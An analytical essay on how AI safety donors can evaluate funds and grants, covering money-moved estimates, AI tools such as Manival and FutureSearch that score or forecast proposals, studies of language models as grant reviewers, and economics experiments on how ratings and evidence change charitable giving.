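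*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) says that Giving What We Can planned to reassess both funds soon because it had last evaluated them in 2023. Both funds announced their closure before that happened. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in global catastrophic risks, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. Donors interested in AI therefore have no recommended fund this December. Giving What We Can lists the Founders Pledge fund and the new Transformative AI Fund as promising options, but hasn't evaluated them.

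It expects to evaluate several funds in early 2027. Until then, it will probably hold some of the money that the Risks and Resilience Fund has received since October, arguing that a better-informed choice is worth the wait. A donor who thinks AI safety groups need money urgently might disagree, and can give directly to one of the unevaluated funds.

### Estimating money moved

"Money moved" is the amount people donate because of an evaluator's recommendations. GiveWell has published estimates of this amount for global health for many years. It counts donations through its website and gifts that donors or charities attribute to its research. It reports Good Ventures' money separately, because including such a large donor could hide changes in everyone else's giving.

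A tracked link shows that a donor came straight from a recommendation to a charity's donation page. It doesn't record a gift from someone who reads the recommendation in November and gives through a donor-advised fund in January. Surveys can identify these gifts, but only if donors reply and remember what influenced them.

Suppose the charities in a guide receive $2 million from individuals in December, including $120,000 through the guide's links. The charities survey their donors. Those who reply gave half of the $2 million, and they attribute a quarter of that, or $250,000, to the guide. The guide influenced $500,000 in total if the other donors are similar, but only $250,000 if none of them used it. Both figures already include the $120,000 from the links.

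The next step is to subtract gifts that the same charities would have received anyway:

money moved = influenced gifts × (1 − share that would have come anyway)

| Share that would have come anyway | If the guide influenced $250,000 | If the guide influenced $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 80% | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The same survey is consistent with anything from $50,000 to $400,000. Uncertainty about the donors who didn't reply accounts for a factor of two in that range, and the discount for a factor of four. The discount is also the hardest part to measure, because it depends on donors' guesses about what they would have done without the guide. Donors who like the guide may give it too much credit, and those who value their independence may give it too little.

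Even after the discount, moved money is not necessarily new to the field. Suppose the guide moved $250,000, and donors would otherwise have given $200,000 of it to other AI safety groups and kept the remaining $50,000. If the recommended groups do 5 units of good per dollar and the others do 4, redirecting the $200,000 adds 200,000 units. The $50,000 of new giving adds 250,000 units, so a fifth of the money produces more than half of the benefit. This assumes that other funders don't respond by giving the recommended groups less.

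Two evaluators can also count the same gift. If a donor gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund on Giving What We Can's advice, and the money then goes to Longview's fund, both organizations might reasonably count it.

No one appears to have published an estimate of this kind for recommendations in AI safety alone. Longview Philanthropy reports that the Emerging Challenges Fund granted more than $3.5 million, including money for biosecurity and nuclear risk. If 80% of this would have gone to similar projects anyway, the fund added about $700,000 to such work. If 20% would have, it added about $2.8 million. GiveWiki, the earlier site that ranked projects by their supporters, let donors register their gifts and let charities veto false entries. This could confirm that a donation had happened but couldn't show whether a recommendation had caused it.

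### Manival's automated scores

AI tools can examine far more proposals than a human evaluator has time to read. Manifund introduced one called Manival in June 2025, after a few weeks of work. The user chooses criteria, such as the team's expertise or the strength of its theory of impact. An AI search tool then looks for evidence online and scores the proposal on each criterion, with reasons. A language model combines these results into an overall evaluation with a score from 0 to 10 (Nottingham, 2025, *Announcing Manival*).

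Users can change the criteria to suit their priorities. Manifund's Austin Chen weighted the team heavily, while Nottingham wanted to consider what else its members could do with their time. Manival can also simulate a specific grantmaker's opinion, and Nottingham showed an example for Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who writes about AI risk. Nottingham warned that simulated scores might differ from the real person's views, and expected Manival to be most useful for finding projects that deserve a closer look.

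An early test by a commenter, Trevor Levin, supports this caution. Levin tried Manival on an applicant he knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had deducted points for a supposed lack of information about the team's background, although it had plenty. A donor who didn't know the applicant might have believed the score.

Levin also asked how Manival would deal with adverse selection. Chen suggested adding a search for signs that Open Philanthropy had funded a project two years ago but had since turned it down. This could help when someone has published the refusal, but funders rarely publish refusals. Chen considered adverse selection a fairly minor problem compared with the shortage of good projects and active donors. Levin thought it mattered more for large gifts, established organizations and risky projects, and advised donors giving six figures or more to also ask professional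 grantmakers.

Nottingham suggested that applicants could run their own proposals through Manival to see what needed clarifying. This could save everyone time, but applicants could also keep rewriting a proposal until its score rose, without improving the project. Donors who use Manival would then see the higher score.

### Forecasting what a gift would change

FutureSearch tried to estimate how much difference a donation would make. In August 2026, it published AI-generated forecasts for 18 public proposals, which together asked for about $15.8 million. A FutureSearch employee wrote the post presenting them and disclosed the affiliation. The forecasts are free to read and the app is free to try, but the company has an interest in showing that donors need such forecasts.

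FutureSearch's method, which it calls decision forecasting, compares the chance of an outcome if a donor gives with the chance if the donor doesn't. Comparing funded and unfunded projects would be misleading, because donors choose projects they expect to succeed. For example, suppose 70% of funded projects succeed and 30% of unfunded ones do. If 55% of the funded projects would have succeeded anyway, the money raised their success rate by 15 percentage points, not 40.

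For each proposal, FutureSearch asked whether, by the end of 2028, someone outside the project would take a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and was based on the project's new work. The exact test varied. For Transluce, two AI companies or government safety institutes would have to document the use of its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't suit the question, such as the community space Mox.

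The AI forecast what would happen if the hypothetical donor gave nothing, part of the request or the full amount. Other donors might still give in the first case, so the forecasts allow for some displacement. On average, the AI ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal, but it didn't contact the applicants. The table shows six of the results, with the gain per $100,000 added.

| Project | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
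|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
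| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

ControlAI has the largest gain of all 18 proposals, but its request is 20 times as large as AI Safety Camp's, and the camp's gain per dollar is about 6.5 times as high. The better choice also depends on how much a donor values each outcome. A dollar to ControlAI does more good if the donor thinks that 250 parliamentarians signing its statements would be worth more than about 6.5 times as much as two groups adopting the camp's work. Below that ratio, a dollar to the camp does more good.

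Forecasts for partial funding can change the comparison again. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance of success by 15 percentage points, or 6 points per $100,000, while the next $750,000 adds only about 2 points per $100,000. The first $250,000 therefore matches the camp per dollar if ControlAI's outcome is worth only 3.3 times as much as the camp's. A donor with $1 million could also fund the whole camp and still have $950,000 for ControlAI. FutureSearch warns against treating the order of its table as a ranking.

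The measured gain from a donation also depends on the chosen threshold, even though the donation's real effects do not. If ControlAI needed only 100 signatures, it might be almost certain to succeed without the gift, so the measured gain would be small. If it needed 1,000, it might be almost certain to fail even with the gift, so the measured gain would again be small.

A low gain can also have several explanations other than poor work. Timaeus may be able to raise its money elsewhere now that it has merged with Resolution. Tarbell's outcome is already likely, so any gift could add at most 22 points.

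Adoption is also only a rough sign of impact. If a government adopted a bad policy because of a project's research, this would count as a success in the forecast. FutureSearch adds that its AI spends less time on red flags that barely affect the chance of success, even though donors should care about them.

These forecasts will be hard to check because, by the end of 2028, observers will know whether each outcome happened at the funding level the project received, but not what would have happened at the other levels. All 18 forecasts rise with each increase in funding. That is plausible, but an AI might raise its estimate when told that a project would receive more money, even if it had found no evidence that the money would help. A commenter quoted by Chen considers AI "superhuman at forecasting", but even if this is true, a donor still has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

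### How language models compare with human reviewers

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compares language models' average scores with the original human reviewers' scores on 142 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994. Six medium-sized models scored each application five times for its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

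The measure of agreement was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between a model and the reviewers was 0.22, and the best model reached 0.33. The correlation between two human panels scoring the same applications was 0.62, but this figure is uncertain because only 26 applications went to two panels.

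The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the research. The models' evaluations also agreed more with each other, at 0.34, than with the humans' evaluations, so a donor who consults several models may get less independent advice than it seems.

The comparison may understate the models' ability. The researchers removed applicants' personal details, while reviewers in a small country may have known many applicants. They also chose models that a funder could run on its own computers to keep applications confidential, and much stronger models now exist. Earlier studies of grant reviews in the United States and Europe often found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 between individual reviewers, so a single reviewer's opinion isn't a very demanding standard.

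Agreement with human reviewers may not be the right standard either. A 1997 study of the same Swedish fellowship competition found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that copied the reviewers perfectly would have copied this bias. To learn whether AI can choose good grants, researchers would need to compare its scores with what the projects later achieved.

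AI can be useful without matching experts' overall judgment. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* describes a test of a GPT-4 tool at MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs. The tool was most reliable at simple checks, such as whether a proposal included everything required. Inexperienced reviewers became more consistent with its help, while experienced ones used it selectively. It didn't make individual reviews much faster.

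### Whether AI evaluations have changed grants

Sandström and Thelwall describe how the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to identify the weakest research proposals, which two experts then check quickly. If both experts agree that a proposal is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews.

La Caixa has saved only a small number of reviews this way. To see why, suppose it receives 600 proposals, which would normally need 1,800 detailed reviews. The model flags 200 as weak, and the experts agree to reject 60. This avoids 180 detailed reviews but requires 400 quick ones. If a quick review takes a fifth as long, the foundation saves the equivalent of 100 detailed reviews, or less than 6% of the work.

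Neither Nottingham nor FutureSearch names an AI safety grant that changed because of their tools. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that AI tools helped evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, but does not say that the tools changed any grants.

There is some evidence that AI advice can change reviewers' minds. At the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI research conference, organizers offered reviewers AI suggestions after they had written their first reviews. Sandström and Thelwall report that 27% of those who accepted the suggestions then changed their reviews. A grant round could similarly show evaluators an AI's evaluation after they have proposed allocations, let them revise their proposals, and save both versions.

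## Studies of how information changes giving to other charities

Donors seldom record what they would have given without a recommendation. Economists therefore compare people who received different information because of chance or an arbitrary rule. The best cases come from charities outside AI safety that have thousands of donors to compare.

### Stars from Charity Navigator

Charity Navigator, an American website founded in 2001, gives large charities up to four stars. The stars are based on a score out of 100 for finances and governance, which the site calculates mostly from tax filings. A charity gains points for spending little on administration and loses them if it has no conflict-of-interest policy. The score doesn't measure how much good the charity does.

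Charities with more stars might raise more money because good managers improve both ratings and fundraising, rather than because donors respond to the stars. Comparing charities on either side of a cut-off helps to separate these explanations. A score of 90 earns four stars, so donors see four stars for a charity with 90.2 points and three for one with 89.8, though the two are probably much alike. If charities just above the cut-off go on to raise more than those just below it, the extra star is the most likely reason.

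*Charity Ratings* (Yörük, 2016) used this method on 5,400 charities rated between 2007 and 2010. Across all of them, an extra star had little effect on contributions, often too little to distinguish from chance. But it raised contributions by 19.5% for relatively small charities, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as those with less than $8.5 million in assets and fairly low fundraising expenses.

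Earlier estimates varied widely. Yörük cites one study of 405 charities in which an extra star was associated with 39% more in private donations, another that put the figure at 3% to 8%, and a study of 51 charities in Washington State that found no significant relationship. Most of these studies had no good way to separate the effect of the star from that of the charity's quality.

The cut-off method works only if charities can't choose which side of the line they land on. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021) shows that they have some control over this. In the ratings from 2002 to 2019, excluding two years when the rules changed, 6,697 scores fell between 89 and 90 and 7,644 between 90 and 91. Charities that can raise their score just enough to gain a star may also be good at fundraising, so Yörük's comparison probably overstates the star's effect.

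Mayo got around this problem by studying a surprise change to Charity Navigator's ratings. On June 1, 2016, Charity Navigator began to average several financial measures over three years instead of using only the latest year, and added a measure of debt. About 19% of the charities gained a star overnight and 8% lost one. The charities couldn't have prepared for the change, since the new scores used figures they had already filed.

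Charities that moved from three stars to four raised 6% more in the following period than charities that stayed at three. The average rated charity receives about $11 million a year, so 6% is about $660,000. Moving from two stars to three raised contributions by 8%. The journal version of the paper, Mayo (2025), also reports the 6% figure.

It's less clear which charities benefit most. In the 2021 version, charities with less than $1 million in net assets gained 11% from a fourth star, and large charities gained nothing from a third. In a later article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Mayo reported that charities with more than $5.6 million gained 9% from a fourth star and 12% from a third. The definitions of size differ, but the results for the third star are still hard to reconcile. Mayo's data also combine individual gifts with foundation and government grants, so they can't show who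 responded to the stars.

Losing a star had no statistically significant effect. Yörük describes a similar result in New York, where a "pass" from the Better Business Bureau's charity watchdog increased contributions but a "did not pass" didn't reduce them. Mayo suggests that existing donors may not check a charity's rating again once they have decided it's good. If so, bad news about a charity mainly reaches people who weren't giving to it yet.

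Mayo also examined whether the upgraded charities took money from others. Total contributions rose from $99.8 billion to $105.8 billion around the rule change, while contributions to two-star charities fell from $17.0 billion to $13.3 billion. Mayo takes the fall as a sign that some of the gains came at the expense of two-star charities. This evidence is weak because the two-star figure would have fallen even if no donor had given differently, if charities that rose to three stars dropped out of it. Some charities must also appear in both groups, since the $17.0 billion and the $92.8 billion that Mayo gives for three- and four-star charities add up to more than the total.

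The stars also affected how charities behaved. An extra point that didn't cross a cut-off was associated with only 0.8% more in contributions, compared with almost 8% for an extra star, so a charity with 89 points, just short of a cut-off, had a strong reason to gain one more. Mayo estimates that charities near a cut-off scored about 2 points higher than they would have under a rating without cut-offs. To gain that much from administrative savings alone, a charity would have had to halve its administrative spending. Some charities cut costs, but others raised their scores by misreporting or relabeling their expenses.

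### A fundraising letter with scientific evidence

Charity Navigator's stars contain little information about results. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested how donors respond when told that a program works. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* describes their study of 21,643 people who had recently given to Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with training. In an earlier randomized trial in Peru, women offered both credit and business training earned 16% higher profits.

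In June 2007, the charity sent everyone its usual request for money. One randomly chosen group received only this request. A second group also received a page about a woman the program had helped. A third received the same page with a different last paragraph, which reported that "rigorous scientific methodologies" had shown that the program worked. A second mailing in October 2008 named researchers linked to Yale as the source. Karlan and Wood counted gifts for five months after each mailing.

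Overall, the scientific paragraph changed neither the number of people who gave nor how much they gave. But people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 (14%) more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. Among people who had given less than $100, the share who gave again fell by 1.4 percentage points, from 27.5%.

Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors care more about results, while analysis interrupts the feeling that makes smaller donors give. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because larger donors may also be richer, better educated or more attached to the charity. The evidence also replaced part of a personal story, so the small donors may have been reacting to the loss of that part rather than to the science.

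The letter also described only one charity, so it could persuade donors to give more to Freedom from Hunger but couldn't help them judge whether another charity would do more good with the money. A larger gift might have come from the donor's savings or from money they would otherwise have given elsewhere, and the charity's records couldn't show which.

### Which facts donors look for

Freedom from Hunger's donors received evidence they hadn't asked for, but laboratory experiments can test whether people want such information. In *Truth in giving*, Fong and Oberholzer-Gee (2011) had participants divide money between themselves and a real poor person. Participants could pay to learn something about why the person was poor, and about a third did. Most of the buyers used the information to withhold money from recipients they considered less deserving, so total giving fell sharply.

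In *Making an impact?*, Metzger and Günther (2019) offered participants three kinds of information before they decided on a donation to an aid organization: who would receive the help, how much went on administration, and how much the donation would improve recipients' welfare. Participants were most interested in who the recipients were. They asked least for the information about welfare, which is the closest of the three to what a donor needs to judge marginal value. *The Relevance of Aid Effectiveness for Private and Public Donors* (Metzger 2015), the thesis that first presented the experiment, reports that only 29% of participants on average made an informed decision.

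Participants who learned the recipient type gave more on average, and those who learned the administrative costs gave less. Those who learned the impact gave the same on average, because they gave more to high-impact projects and less to low-impact ones. Shifting donations this way can do a lot of good, even though a fundraiser who looked only at total donations would see no effect. Suppose two projects receive $100 each, and one does 5 units of good per dollar while the other does 1. Together they do 600 units. If information moves $20 from the worse project to the better one, they do 680 units, 13% more.

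Metzger tested the theory that some donors avoid learning about impact so that they have an excuse to keep their money. Some participants behaved that way, but half of those who didn't seek information were generous in other tests and donated without it. They may not have understood the figures, or may not have trusted them.

How charities are presented also affects giving. Caviola (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, argues that people often rely on a charity's overhead because they find cost-effectiveness hard to judge when they see only one charity. When participants saw two charities side by side, they based their donations on cost-effectiveness. A number such as $2,000 per life saved means little to most people until they see that another charity needs $20,000.

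### Whether donors know how much charities differ

A donor who thinks all charities are about equally good has little reason to compare them. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, asked several groups how many times more effective the best charities helping the world's poorest people are than the average such charity.

| Group | Number of people | Median answer |
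|---|---|---|
| American online participants | 168 | 1.5 |
| Students at Oxford | 200 | 2 |
| People in the effective altruism movement | 861 | 50 |
| Experts on global poverty and charity evaluation | 45 | 100 |

The experts' answers ranged from about 2 to 450,000, with the middle half between 14 and 200. Still, three-quarters of the experts answered at least 14, while three-quarters of the online participants and students answered 4 or less.

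The Happier Lives Institute (2025) found a still larger gap in a newer survey. It estimated that the best charities in the world are about 1,000 times better than a typical charity in a rich country such as the UK, and that people underestimate the difference by a factor of more than 300. This comparison spans countries and causes, so the ratio should be larger than in a comparison of only charities for the poor. The institute evaluates charities and wants donors to think that choosing carefully matters.

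Caviola and colleagues then tested whether correcting the mistake changes how people choose to give. They told some of 423 online participants that the best charities were 1.5 times as effective as average, told others 100 times, and gave the rest no figure. Participants could give a hypothetical $100 entirely to a top charity or split it $60 to $40 with an average one. Of those told 100 times, 55.6% gave everything to the top charity, compared with 38.0% of those told 1.5 times and 37.3% of those given no figure.

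In every group, people who wanted to do the most good would have given the whole $100 to the better charity, even if it was only 1.5 times as good. Almost half of those told that one charity was 100 times as good still gave $40 to the other. They may have wanted to be fair to both. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) likewise found that both mistaken beliefs and weak motivation keep people from giving effectively.

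Three more experiments, which the researchers left out of the main paper, make the result look less reliable. *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* describes one in which 515 people could divide $100 between real charities however they liked. Those told that the ratio was 1.5 gave the top charity an average of $65.42, and those told it was 100 gave $70.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants remembered and believed the ratio they were told, but it barely affected how they divided the money.

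In another experiment, with 335 people, hearing that the ratio was 100 rather than 1.5 raised the top charity's share by only $1.90. When participants also heard that most people believe the ratio is 1.5, the difference grew to $21.20. The information apparently affects giving much more when people realize that it contradicts what they had assumed.

In the third experiment, participants saw five real charities, one of which was among the most effective, and could spend $50 of a $100 donation to learn which one it was. Of those who had been told that it was 100 times as good as the others, 60.0% paid, compared with 14.8% of those who had been told that it was 1.5 times as good.

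Both majorities made the better choice. Write r for the ratio. A donor who picks at random has one chance in five of finding the best charity, so the whole $100 does as much good on average as this amount given to an average charity:

100 × (r + 4) / 5

Paying leaves $50 for the best charity, and that $50 is worth 50r. If r is 100, paying gives $5,000 instead of $2,080. If r is 1.5, it gives $75 instead of $110. Paying is worthwhile if r is above about 2.7.

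The stakes were tiny, however. The researchers donated $100 in total and divided it according to everyone's choices, so each of the 236 participants controlled about 42 cents. Participants also knew that the answer they were buying was correct, whereas donors can never be sure that an evaluator's report is correct.

### What happens after a random first gift

Donors also get information from each other's gifts. In the cascade model, people copy earlier choices even when those choices were based on little evidence. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, tested whether something similar happens on Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for creative projects. They chose 200 new projects with no funding yet and gave money to a random 100 of them.

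Because the projects were chosen at random, the first gift revealed nothing about their quality. Yet about 70% of the projects that received one later attracted more money, roughly twice the rate for the others, according to SUNY, the university system where van de Rijt worked. Ordinary fundraising records can't isolate the effect of an early gift, because good projects tend to attract both early and late donors. National Geographic pointed out that outside experiments, an early lead may sometimes reflect merit, though hardly anyone examines every project to check.

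*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that in a second study, giving twice as much money didn't produce twice as much success. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial boost is what matters, and that it helps most when people start with very little.

Kickstarter pays a project only if it reaches its target, so a first gift makes it slightly more likely that the project will receive the next one. The later donors may have been responding to this rather than copying anyone's judgment. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by lowering some projects' targets by the amount of the gift instead of giving the money.

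The same team also added signatures to a random selection of 200 online petitions and found no significant effect on later signing, but that test may have been too small. In 2016, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions that were much more alike, and found that the more signatures they added, the more people signed. Signing a petition costs nothing, so these results are weaker evidence about donors than the Kickstarter test.

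### New money or redirected money

None of these studies gives much reason to expect that better information will increase total giving. The table lists the effect on total giving separately from the effect on where the money went.

| Study | What varied | Total giving | Where it made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | An extra star | Effect unclear | Upgraded charities raised 6% to 8% more |
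| Karlan and Wood | Evidence from a trial | No overall change | Larger past donors gave more, and fewer small ones gave |
| Fong and Oberholzer-Gee | Facts about the recipient | Fell | Buyers held money back from people they thought less deserving |
| Metzger and Günther | Impact of the donation | No average change | High-impact projects gained and low-impact ones lost |
| Caviola and colleagues | Size of the differences | Fixed by the experiment | More people chose only the top charity |
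| Van de Rijt and colleagues | A random first gift | Not measured | Projects with a first gift attracted more donors |

Redirection is the more common result, and it depends on donors being able to compare charities. Caviola's experiments showed charities side by side, which made the better choice obvious, while Freedom from Hunger's letter gave donors only one option. The effect also varies a lot between people. In the letter experiment, the average effect was zero because a useful increase among some donors was offset by a decrease among others.

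*Previous experimental evidence (ours and others)*, a review of studies that gave donors facts about effectiveness, describes the evidence as limited and mixed. Laboratory studies can show why people respond, but they use small or imaginary sums. Studies of real donors giving real money usually can't show which other gifts people gave up, the same problem that makes money-moved estimates so uncertain.

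### How far this applies to AI safety

The most obvious difference is the size of the donors. The average response of thousands of small donors is a poor guide to what one foundation will do. Karlan and Wood's "large" donors had given $100. If a good rating raised individual donations to MIRI by 6%, that would add about $108,000 to the $1.8 million from MIRI's last fundraiser. If a review led Coefficient Giving to move 1% of the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI in 2026, that would be $10 million, over 90 times as much.

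Professional grantmakers also know more to begin with. A star probably helps a small charity because donors have never heard of the charity. Coefficient's staff may already know most of what they could learn from a public review of a well-known lab.

Donors in these experiments were not told how much money a charity still needed or who else was about to give. For AI safety funders, this may be the most valuable information, because it determines how much a gift displaces other donors' money. The Kickstarter test comes closest to providing it. In that test, a visible gift attracted more money, but a foundation might respond to such a gift by cutting its own grant.

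A second difference is that no one can run a trial like the one in Peru on a plan to prevent a catastrophe. At best, a donor can buy an informed opinion, which may be wrong. In the example of five charities, where one is 100 times as good as each of the others, wrong advice would lead the donor to one of the other four. If the advice is right less than about 41% of the time, spending half of the donation on it does less good on average than giving the full amount to a charity picked at random, even though the advice may be twice as accurate as guessing.

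This argument applies mostly to small donors, because advice takes up a much smaller share of a large donor's gift. Someone with $10 million who spends $100,000 on the same advice gives up only 1%, so the advice would only have to raise the chance of picking the best option from 20% to 20.2% to be worth buying. Large AI safety donors therefore have good reason to pay for research that they expect to be quite unreliable, as long as it is at least slightly better than guessing.

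Evaluators' ratings might be inaccurate. Metzger's thesis also examined how Germany's development bank rated its own drinking-water projects. The bank's effectiveness ratings were only weakly related to data on how much safe water people were getting, although both were supposed to measure the same thing. AI safety evaluators have no comparable outcome data to check their ratings against, so they could make similar mistakes for years without finding out.

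Evaluators in AI safety also disagree about what helps. The poverty experts gave very different ratios, but they were all counting lives saved. Two AI safety evaluators can disagree about whether a campaign to slow AI development lowers the risk or raises it. A donor who hears from both may reasonably return to their own opinion, so the information changes nothing. If they hear from only one, they may follow that person, and the effect then depends on which evaluator reached them first.

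The evidence on how charities game ratings probably applies to AI safety better than the evidence on donors does. Charities changed their accounts to gain a star worth 6% more in donations, even though they had to file those accounts with the tax authorities. An AI safety group might gain millions from a higher rating, and much of what evaluators would rate, such as its theory of impact, doesn't appear in any audited document. A rating with a sharp line between "recommended" and "not recommended" would give groups near the line the strongest incentive to exaggerate. Publishing the evaluator's estimate and its uncertainty would weaken that incentive.

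Researchers could repeat some of these experiments with AI safety donors, but they could reliably detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as small as the one among Freedom from Hunger's small donors, from 27.5% to 26.1%, they would need about 16,000 people in each group. Longview's public fund reported 2,171 donors in all. Detecting a shift like the one in Caviola's experiment, from 38.0% to 55.6%, would take about 130 people in each group, so a fund of Longview's size could test whether showing projects side by side changes which ones its donors choose.

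For the largest funders, randomizing proposals makes more sense than randomizing people. The before-and-after test suggested earlier for AI evaluations would also work here if a foundation's staff saw outside reviews for only a random half of the proposals. Comparing how staff revised their funding decisions in each half would show how much the reviews changed that foundation's giving.
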